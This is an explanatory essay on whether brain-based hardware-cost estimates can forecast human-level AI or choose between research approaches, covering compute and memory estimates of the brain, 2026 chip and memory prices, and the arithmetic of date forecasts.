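# Can hardware-cost estimates choose between approaches to AI? The argument and its record

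## What is a hardware-cost estimate of AI, and what is it supposed to decide?

A hardware-cost estimate of AI is an estimate of how much computing power and memory a machine would need to match human intelligence, and of what that hardware would cost. Researchers have published such estimates since 1950. Many start from the human brain. The researcher works out roughly how much computation a brain performs, looks up the price of computers that fast, and projects the historical fall in prices forward until the machine becomes affordable. Some people wanted the estimates to help predict when human-level AI would arrive, while others wanted to use them in arguments over which approach to building AI deserved money and researchers.

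A hardware-cost estimate that is good enough for forecasting can be nearly useless for choosing a method, mostly for arithmetic reasons. The two uses are easy to confuse because both start from the same number.

### Units and bills

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Earlier writers used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, which can be converted to FLOP/s only roughly. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, used a formula that other researchers had fitted to real computers to convert 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is about a third of what she would have got by counting each instruction as one operation. She thought the conversion had "plenty of precision" for finding a date.

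Modern AI systems need computation both for training and for running. Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses, once, to produce a model. Running compute is the FLOP/s the finished system needs to operate at a given speed, for as long as it is in use. An estimate of the brain's computing speed is an estimate of running compute. Estimating training compute from it also requires a theory of how long the machine must train and on how much data.

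The cost of a training run can be estimated by dividing its total FLOP by the number one chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, has listed Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a number format common in training. If the run keeps its chips at 40 percent of that peak, it takes about 350 million chip-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a rate of $2.74 an hour for actual transactions in mid-October. The run would cost about $950 million at that rate, or $1.2 billion at the median advertised rate of $3.53.

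One way to estimate the hourly cost of compute is to spread the hardware's purchase price over its life. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* used 2015 prices of about $3 × 10⁻⁹ per FLOP/s, or $7 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hour over five years of use. A machine of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s therefore cost about $3 million, or $70 an hour. An H100 is rated at that speed, though in less precise arithmetic, and Epoch AI puts its 2025 price at $26,000. Over five years, that is 59 cents an hour for the chip alone. Renting one costs more than four times as much, because the rent also covers the server, the building, the electricity and the owner's margin. Two estimates that agree about AI can therefore differ by a factor of four or five because one uses the chip's purchase price and the other uses the rent.

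A cost estimate that counts only operations is reliable only while operations are the scarce part of the machine. The machine also needs working memory (DRAM), which is fast and holds what the processor is using at the moment, and storage, which is slower and far cheaper, at about $30 a terabyte in AI Impacts' 2015 figures. It also needs communication, the capacity to move data between its parts. AI Impacts priced all three for a machine equal to the brain but warned against adding the results up, since a buyer who pays for communication capacity also gets FLOP/s with the same hardware. The same difficulty applies to chips in 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares hardware for running models by its memory and the links between chips as well as by its FLOP/s.

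### Four approaches

An approach here means a general way of building AI. With hand-written programs, people write the knowledge and the rules of reasoning, and the computer carries them out. With trained neural networks, people specify a large network of simple adjustable units, and a training procedure adjusts it on examples. The leading systems of 2026 are trained neural networks. Whole brain emulation would run a detailed software model of a particular brain. In simulated evolution, the computer varies programs over many generations and keeps the ones that do best.

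The main expense differs by approach. Hand-written programs cost mostly salaries. A neural network needs heavy computing for training, and running it adds a further cost. Simulated evolution needs most of its computing before it produces anything worth running. The cost of running a brain emulation depends on how much biological detail the model has to include, and scanning the brain is a separate expense. A single figure for "the hardware that human-level AI needs" leaves out these differences, which is a smaller problem in a forecast than in a comparison of approaches.

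In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the roboticist Hans Moravec recalls an early disagreement of this sort with his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy held in the 1970s that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought the next step was a far bigger computer. He was working on computer vision and found his machine hopelessly slow even at that. He estimated that the brain performs about a trillion operations per second, while the computers available to AI researchers performed a million. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale effort could close the gap in about ten years for a few billion dollars, and that researchers could evolve the algorithms on the computer as it grew.

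### Two arguments

The dating argument runs as follows. Human-level AI needs an amount of hardware X; the price of X is falling at a steady rate; so AI will arrive around the year Y in which X becomes affordable. It needs four premises:

1. The estimate of X is roughly right.
2. The price goes on falling at about the rate of the past.
3. The forecaster knows what somebody will pay.
4. Hardware is what holds AI back, so that working software appears soon after the hardware becomes affordable.

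Most of the philosophical dispute is about the last premise. Grace describes two extremes. At one, the brain uses easy algorithmic ideas, and the first group with enough hardware will succeed after trying a little. At the other, the brain depends on big algorithmic secrets, and no plausible warehouse of computers can make up for not knowing them. She expects the truth to lie somewhere between, and concludes only that human-level AI is disproportionately likely to appear when brain-scale hardware arrives. That conclusion seems to me about as strong as the premise can support. The premise can justify a higher probability around a date, but predicting the date itself requires further assumptions.

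The premise about the budget can matter as much as the premise about the brain. Moravec assumed that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Grace thought somebody would build one by the time it cost $1 million, since a machine that replaces a $50-an-hour worker for three years is worth about that much. Even if they agreed on every fact about brains and computers, their forecasts could differ by more than a decade.

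The argument for choosing between approaches by hardware cost has a cheapness version and a leverage version. The cheapness version is that researchers should pursue approach A because it needs less hardware than approach B. This follows only if both approaches would reach the goal, hardware makes up a large part of the cost of each, and the gap between the two estimates is larger than their errors. The second condition matters because a hand-written program that runs on a cheap computer can still be expensive if writing it means paying a century of salaries.

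According to the leverage version, only A improves as hardware gets cheaper, so A will win in the end even if it looks worse now. This version hardly needs X. It needs two things that an estimate of the brain's speed doesn't provide: evidence about how each approach responds to more computing, and some reason to think that better hardware will improve A more than researchers' ingenuity could improve B in the same years.

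### The date formula

The dating argument reduces to one line:

years to wait = halving time of the price × log₂(cost now ÷ budget)

The logarithm is the number of times the price has to halve before the cost meets the budget. For example, Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that performed over 10 trillion operations per second, for a record low price of about $6 million. In the 1980s he had estimated the whole brain at 10 trillion operations per second and set a target price of $10,000. Going from $6 million to $10,000 is a 600-fold fall, or 9.2 halvings. If prices halve every 18 months, that takes about 14 years, so the machine would reach the target price in 2018.

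Now suppose the brain needs ten times as much. The cost in 2004 becomes $60 million, and the formula adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, halvings, which take five years. An error by a factor k in the requirement moves the date by the halving time multiplied by log₂ k, however far off the date was. An error in the halving time instead changes the whole wait by the same proportion.

| Assumptions, starting from 2004 | Fall in price needed | Wait | Year |
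|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion operations per second, $10,000, halving in 1.5 years | 600-fold | 13.8 years | 2018 |
| Requirement ten times higher | 6,000-fold | 18.8 years | 2023 |
| Requirement ten times higher and budget of $1,000 | 60,000-fold | 23.8 years | 2028 |
| As in the first row, but halving in 1.2 years | 600-fold | 11.1 years | 2015 |
| As in the first row, but halving in 2.3 years | 600-fold | 21.2 years | 2025 |

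Moravec later raised the requirement to 100 trillion operations and lowered the budget to $1,000. He expected that combination in about 2030, close to the date in the third row. The halving time of 1.2 years matches Grace's rule that prices fall tenfold in about four years, and 2.3 years is the slow end of the range that Epoch AI now gives for AI chips. These two rates give dates ten years apart, the same shift that a hundredfold error in the requirement would cause if prices halved every 18 months.

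### Prices and quantities in 2026

Epoch AI divides the computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the dollars spent on them. Since 2023 that ratio has grown by about 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years and grows tenfold in a little under six. It grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The computing power figures come from specification sheets, and performance on real tasks can be quite different.

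The amount of computing used for AI has grown faster than its price has fallen. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Training compute per dollar has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, close to what cheaper chips would supply on their own, so most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending by developers.

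The formula holds the budget fixed, so it overstates the wait when spending is growing. If a training run needs 600 times as much compute as developers can afford today, and affordable compute grows fivefold a year, the wait is four years. With falling chip prices alone, it would be nearly 16. But spending cannot grow 3.5-fold a year for long, because a run that costs $1 billion today would cost over $500 billion after five years. A forecaster therefore has to guess when spending will level off, and in practice that guess may matter more than anything about the brain.

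Some hardware prices have also risen. DRAM that once sold for 20 to 30 cents a gigabit now costs about $2, according to industry figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. At that price, a terabyte of working memory costs about $16,000, up from about $2,000, which undoes three halvings. In *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), TrendForce expects memory to account for 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Rents on old chips have risen too. On a call in November, Nvidia's finance chief described customers renewing leases on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, at up to twice the original price, as Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports. A shortage can keep prices high for years while chips improve, and a forecaster who extrapolates from chip design alone will miss it.

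The amount of computing needed for a given level of AI performance is also falling. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, far faster than chips have become cheaper, because the software improves too.

### Why the same error does more harm to a choice

A forecaster who is unsure of the hardware requirement by a factor of ten either way can still give a useful estimate, such as "2018, give or take five years", because hardware prices fall over time. A funder with the same uncertainty has to buy at today's prices, so the cost could be ten times higher or lower than estimated.

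Comparing two approaches is harder than estimating the cost of one, because the hardware requirements of both are uncertain. Suppose approach A seems to need $500 million of hardware and approach B $5 billion, and each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. B might then cost a thousand times as much as A, or a tenth as much. Errors about chip prices cancel out of the ratio because both approaches use the same chips. Errors about the requirements usually will not cancel, because the evidence about how much detail an emulation needs has little to do with the evidence about how much training a neural network needs.

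Falling prices also make any cost advantage the funder finds less important. If B needs ten times the hardware of A and prices halve every 18 months, B will cost in five years what A costs now. For a research programme that will take decades, a five-year delay is a weak reason to prefer A, and a better chance that B will work could easily outweigh it. Only a gap of many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) would exceed the errors in the estimates and still matter after prices had fallen.

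Grace's figures for brain emulation show how the same uncertainty can allow a rough date forecast but make it hard to compare approaches on cost. She started from a 2008 report by the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom and used the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop had considered most plausible, which required 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. At 2015 prices, these came to about $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. Using the $100-an-hour cost of a human as the budget, the date formula gave 2027, 2043 and 2055. The costs differ by a factor of ten million, but the dates span only 28 years, which is a wide range but still a forecast. A funder in 2015 who wanted to compare the cost of emulation with that of a rival approach would first have had to decide whether emulation cost $100,000 or $1 trillion an hour.

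## How much computing power and memory does the human brain represent?

Grace's prices for emulating a brain ranged from $100,000 to $1 trillion an hour because nobody knows how much of the brain's biology a computer would have to reproduce. The brain has no speed in FLOP/s to measure, because neurons do not do arithmetic on pairs of numbers, so researchers instead estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do the brain's work. They have tried counting the signals that pass between neurons, scaling up from the computing power that programs use to imitate one part of the brain, calculating how much computation the brain's energy could support, and comparing communication within brains and computers.

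*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) is the fullest guide to these methods. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He gives the most weight to the counting method.

### Counting signals

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At each synapse it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. The counting method budgets some computation for every such arrival:

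FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per arriving spike

Carlsmith assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. In the simplest model, each spike adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover effects that a single addition ignores. For example, a synapse's influence rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allotted 40 FLOP to that. The resulting estimate is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

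Older estimates used the same multiplication with different inputs. In 1989, Ralph Merkle multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses per second and got 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second. In 1998, Nick Bostrom assumed 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Estimates of lower firing rates are based on the brain's energy use. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the average neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fires 0.16 times per second. At 1.8 spikes per second, firing would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The agreement between several published counts is weak evidence for any of them, because they share a method and a flaw in it would affect them all.

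The budget also has to cover the rule by which a neuron turns its inputs into spikes. The brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons, so this cost looks negligible at first. But a typical simulation updates every neuron a thousand times per second whether it fires or not, and that makes up the difference. The cost then depends on the model of the neuron:

| Model of the neuron | FLOP per neuron | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
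|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in artificial neural networks | 1 per 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 13 per millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the ion currents | 1,200 per millisecond | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network fitted to a detailed model of one cortical neuron | about 2 × 10⁷ per millisecond | 2 × 10²¹ |

The last row is based on work by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained artificial networks to predict the output of a very detailed simulated neuron. They needed seven layers. When they removed the currents through one type of receptor, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Carlsmith treats the result as suggestive but weak. The researchers thought a smaller network might work, and they were predicting voltages and spike times to the millisecond, a level of precision the brain's abilities may not require.

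Much of the disagreement about neurons concerns their dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most of the input. If each branch does some processing of its own, a model that only sums all the inputs omits that processing. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a limit on how much computation this can add. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow one FLOP per addition and ten for a nonlinear step, such as applying a threshold. Summing everything at once takes 1,010 FLOP. Ten branches that each sum 100 inputs and apply their own nonlinear step raise that to 1,120. The dendrites cannot have more branches than inputs, so the computation can grow at most about elevenfold. However, this limit applies to each update. Compared with an estimate that counts only the spikes that arrive, computing a hundred or a thousand branches every millisecond could still multiply the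 total by a hundred or more.

Learning is another large unknown. Carlsmith guesses that it fits within the same 1 to 100 FLOP per arrival, partly because many of the changes are slow. Energy use also supports this guess. More than half of the energy in the neocortex goes to ordinary signalling, so if energy roughly tracks computation, learning should add less computation than signalling does. He expects the brain's slower chemical signals to add little. For example, a nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of neuropeptides, large signalling molecules that drift between cells.

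### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec avoided most of these questions by asking what a piece of the brain accomplishes. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did something similar. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he took each to report an edge or a movement in its patch of the image, about ten times per second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. So:

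100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS.

That was ten times his figure from the 1980s, because he had changed how he scaled up from the retina. The earlier estimate gave weight to the number of neurons, while the new one used volume. The 1998 essay lists 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, so scaling purely by neurons would have multiplied the retina's figure by only 1,000, giving one million MIPS. The older figure of 10 million MIPS corresponds to a multiplier of 10,000, midway on a logarithmic scale between the neuron ratio of 1,000 and the volume ratio of about 100,000. Neither ratio is obviously right, because volume includes a great deal of wiring, while counting neurons gives equal weight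 to a small retinal cell and a cortical cell with thousands of synapses.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, checked his estimate for the brain against chess. He notes that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had specialised chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is a very weak check, because if the estimate had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

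Estimates for the retina have also risen. The retina can anticipate motion, adapt to changes in lighting and signal the absence of something expected, none of which Moravec's edge detectors do. In a shorter summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith considers neural networks that predict the retina's output on natural images. Scaled to a million fibres, they would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The multiplier from retina to brain ranges from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, mass, volume or energy use. Applying that range to Moravec's figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain, and applying it to the neural-network figures gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

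Carlsmith applies the same method to the visual cortex, using a network that classifies photographs. The network uses 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten images per second that people manage. He assumes that people use 1 percent of the visual cortex for this task, that the visual cortex holds 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, and that a network fully equal to human vision would need 100 times more computing. These assumptions give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls his inputs "very made-up", so the agreement with the counting method is only weak evidence that the estimate is right.

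### Energy

Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, as the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the limit at 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule at room temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. A FLOP involves many bits, and if each FLOP erases ten, the brain can perform at most about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

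This is an upper limit, and it gives little indication of how far below it the brain lies. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Dividing the limit by those factors gives roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits per second, which overlaps, perhaps by luck, with the range obtained by counting. The method is also not conclusive, because Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that erase information.

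Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that Landauer's minimum is the wrong comparison, because a switch running on so little energy gives the wrong answer half the time. Multiplying two quantities to 8-bit precision with noisy electrical charges takes about 100,000 charge carriers, at roughly 0.1 electronvolts each. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications per second, this takes between 0.1 and 2 watts, and the wiring adds up to another watt. Cannell concludes that the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the physical limit for a machine of its kind. At the same energy per multiplication, a brain with 10 watts for computing could do at most 6 × 10¹⁵ multiplications per second, which is far lower than the limit Landauer's minimum implies. This limit depends on the 8-bit assumption, though, and Cannell notes that most synapses are less precise.

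A recent outlying estimate also uses an energy argument. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, simulated small clusters of neurons, mainly of five or ten cells, and found many distinct firing patterns that could in principle store and process information. From these patterns they extrapolated to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole brain. That figure depends almost entirely on the step from ten simulated cells to 86 billion real ones. In support, they note that a brain with this capacity would run at 79 percent of Landauer's limit, but every smaller estimate also satisfies the limit, so it is not evidence for theirs over a smaller one.

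### Communication

A computer can be fast at arithmetic but slow at moving data around. One measure of how fast it moves data is traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links it can follow each second through a huge network. A spike crossing a synapse resembles following one link. AI Impacts estimates the brain's performance at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The supercomputers it examined had about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio, its performance corresponds to roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

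The TEPS figure relies on the counting method again, so it isn't independent evidence. AI Impacts uses 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and multiplying these gives exactly its range. Only the conversion rate, about 590 FLOP per step, is new. It reflects how engineers balanced a handful of supercomputers, and there is little reason to expect brains to share that balance.

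Traversed edges per second (TEPS) is more useful for estimating costs. At 2015 prices, a machine that matched the brain's TEPS cost $200 million to $7 billion, far more than the $3 million for a machine that performed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

### The meaning of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He sees a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. His median of about 10¹⁵ applies to one type of brain model, which he chose because it best fits the evidence from counting.

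The figure is therefore an estimate of what would be enough. Carlsmith compares it to planning a brick bridge by studying the only bridge in the area. Counting that bridge's bricks can show that 100,000 are enough, but not how few a better design would use. If the old bridge is made of steel, the number of bricks it is "equivalent" to is undefined until the planner specifies what the bricks must do. Showing that an amount is enough is easier than showing that it is necessary, which may be why he finds the arguments for going below his range more convincing than those for going above it. He warns that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures.

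The median also excludes the computing needed to find the software. An image classifier that Carlsmith cites used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that having enough hardware can matter little without the right software. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even a simulation that uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for every cell needs under 10⁹ FLOP/s, which any laptop can supply. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

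Later writers have mostly used the number to convert computing power into an equivalent number of brains or minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ to convert a projected supply of chips into a number of AI minds. Sharma uses 10¹⁶, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, to express the world's computing in "brain-equivalents", and presents it as a measure accurate to within a factor of ten. These conversions cover only arithmetic. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the machine has all the memory and communication it needs to keep its processors busy, and supplying those may be the harder part.

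### Memory

The usual estimate of the brain's memory again starts from synapses. Moravec assumed 100 trillion synapses at one byte each, or 100 million megabytes (100 terabytes). He was pleased that this matched his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain's computing power, because computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS.

The byte per synapse is a guess. Bartol and colleagues in 2015 inferred from measurements of synapses that each holds at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Other studies that Carlsmith cites suggest one bit or even a quarter of a bit. The brain would hold 12.5 terabytes if it had 10¹⁴ synapses at one bit each, and nearly 600 terabytes if it had 10¹⁵ synapses at 4.7 bits each. AI Impacts estimated 10 to 100 terabytes. Sharma rounds up to 10¹⁵ bytes, or 1,000 terabytes, though he describes the 4.7 as a number of states,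 which would mean about half as many bits. Ma and Guo arrive at 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes, thousands of times more than the other synapse-based figures, because they count patterns of firing as storage.

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the capacity of human memory from experiments in which people studied text, pictures or other material and were tested later. From their scores he calculated how much information they must have kept to do better than guessing. People took in only about two bits per second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, after allowing for forgetting, that comes to around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. In the 1950s John von Neumann had instead assumed that each of 10¹⁰ nerve cells receives about 14 bits per second and that nothing is ever lost, which gave 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits over 60 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 300 billion.

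Language models provide another way to estimate the brain's memory. A model from 2022 already contained grammar, a large vocabulary and vast general knowledge. If a tenth of the human cortex stores the same sort of material, and that material compresses to about 10 billion bits, the whole cortex would hold about 100 billion bits (12 gigabytes), or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. A person who permanently stored 100 bits per second for 25 years would accumulate slightly less.

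The ceiling is probably not quite that low. Kim Peek, an American with an extraordinary memory, reportedly knew some 9,000 books nearly by heart. Storing them takes around 3 gigabytes even as well-compressed text, so 100 gigabytes would be a safer limit. The comparison also assumes that a 2022 model contained everything human language ability requires, which is close to the point in dispute.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Landauer's experiments and the language-model comparison concern the information a person has learned, while synapse counts concern the capacity of the tissue. A brain could easily need more capacity than that information would fill. Each patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately, whereas a programmer would store one edge detector and reuse it. Synapses also do calculations, so a fact used in a thousand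 calculations may occupy a thousand synapses. Learning may also need spare capacity to keep track of many possibilities before the evidence favours one. A machine that imitates the brain's circuits needs the full capacity, but one that only has to know what a person knows might need only enough memory for the information, though it would probably need extra computation to unpack it.

### Why a fast enough chip may still be too slow

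Carlsmith's median estimate implies that a single H100 can do enough arithmetic for a brain, but the chip has only 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would fill 1,250 such chips. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* similarly finds that a 2021 graphics chip could do the calculations for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory. Someone who linked a thousand of these chips to get the memory could run a thousand copies of the brain at once. The hardware per copy may then be affordable, but running even one copy requires a very large machine.

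AI Impacts priced the brain's memory as storage, at $300 to $3,000 in 2015. But a network that uses its synapses many times per second has to keep them in working memory, and 10 to 100 terabytes of working memory would cost $160,000 to $1.6 million at late-2026 prices.

The speed of the memory matters as much as its size. A processor has to fetch a number from memory before using it, and the rate at which memory delivers data is called its bandwidth. According to figures Sharma reports, Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip performs up to 5 × 10¹⁶ low-precision operations per second and fetches about 22 terabytes per second. To run at full speed, it must use each byte more than 2,000 times. A chip serving many users of the same model can do this because it applies each number it fetches to everyone's requests. A chip running a single brain uses each synapse only once per update. Reading 100 terabytes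 for one update would take Rubin about four and a half seconds, so a hundred updates per second would require the combined bandwidth of about 450 chips.

A program could save most of that by fetching only the synapses where a spike has just arrived. At 10¹⁴ arrivals per second and one byte each, five chips would in theory have enough bandwidth. But those bytes are scattered through memory, and chips fetch scattered bytes much more slowly than neighbouring ones. If a mind fits into 12 gigabytes, one Rubin chip could read all of it more than 1,800 times per second, and bandwidth would hardly matter. So even people who agree on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can disagree about whether a brain's worth of computing takes one chip or several hundred, depending on how much memory they think it needs.

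Moving data also takes energy. Cannell calculates that carrying 10¹⁵ bits of synaptic strengths across the three centimetres between memory and processor would use about 3 kilojoules. Doing so a hundred times per second would draw 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this by storing each strength at the synapse that uses it.

The imbalance has grown since Moravec wrote. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, every two years over the past two decades, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth would widen about 500-fold in twenty years. Memory capacity has also lagged. In 2004, the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, had about a quarter of a byte of memory per FLOP/s. El Capitan, an American supercomputer from twenty years later,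 has about one three-hundredth of a byte. Moravec's rule of one megabyte per MIPS no longer holds, and a forecast that tracks only the price of FLOP/s will give too early a date for any approach that needs a brain's worth of memory.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The table lists the main figures, including the neuroscientist Henry Markram's 2018 estimate of the computing power needed to simulate the brain's molecules in real time.

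| Source | Method | Speed per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1958 | Bits received by each nerve cell | 10¹¹ bits | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ bytes |
| Thomas Landauer, 1986 | Learning experiments | – | 125 megabytes |
| Merkle, 1989 | Synapses × 10 impulses | 10¹⁶ synapse operations | – |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ instructions | 100 terabytes |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Synapses × 100 signals × 5 bits | 10¹⁷ operations | – |
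| AI Impacts, 2015 | Range of earlier estimates; synapses for memory | 10¹³·⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 to 100 terabytes |
| Markram, 2018 | Simulation of molecules | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | – |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mainly counting | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, median 10¹⁵ | – |
| Ma and Guo, 2025 | Firing patterns of small clusters | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes |
| Shiller, 2026 | Adopted from Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ FLOP | – |
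| Sharma, 2026 | Review of earlier estimates | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1,000 terabytes |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from how much biological detail they include. Counting only spikes gives a figure near the bottom of the range. Including ion currents adds a few orders of magnitude, and including individual molecules adds many more. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report on emulation gives estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. Researchers could in principle test whether a detail matters by leaving it out of a model and seeing whether performance suffers. But neuroscientists do not know what most circuits in the brain are for, so they cannot tell whether a simplified version still does its job. Better data may not be enough. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 1970s microprocessor, in which they could observe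 and alter anything, and the methods still failed to reveal how the chip processes information.

The estimates also use different units. Von Neumann counted bits, Moravec counted instructions, Merkle counted events at synapses, and Carlsmith counted additions of about 8-bit precision. Converting between these units can shift an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Biological detail has a much larger effect, but a factor of ten is still enough to move a predicted date by several years.

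The widest disagreement is about whether the computer should copy the brain's mechanism or only match its abilities. Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, while simulating one neuron with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations takes 1.2 million FLOP per second. Moravec knew his figure was probably too low to simulate a real neuron. He meant it for efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without simulating the individual neurons.

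The brain's mechanism gives at best an upper limit on the computing power needed to reproduce its abilities, and how far below that limit a good program can go varies by task. Moravec rated a person doing arithmetic at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second, so the brain's 100 million MIPS overstates the requirement for arithmetic by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. The margin is probably far smaller for seeing, which evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine. Brain emulation has to reproduce the mechanism at whatever level of detail turns out to matter, but hand-written programs and trained networks have to reproduce only the abilities, and we can't infer from the brain how little computing power that might eventually take.

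## Should computing power set the direction of AI research?

Alan Turing thought a machine could imitate human conversation with very little hardware. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine in writing to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with 10⁹ bits of storage (125 megabytes) would play so well that, after five minutes, an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70 percent of the time. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity then ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end and guessed that people use most of that capacity to retain visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

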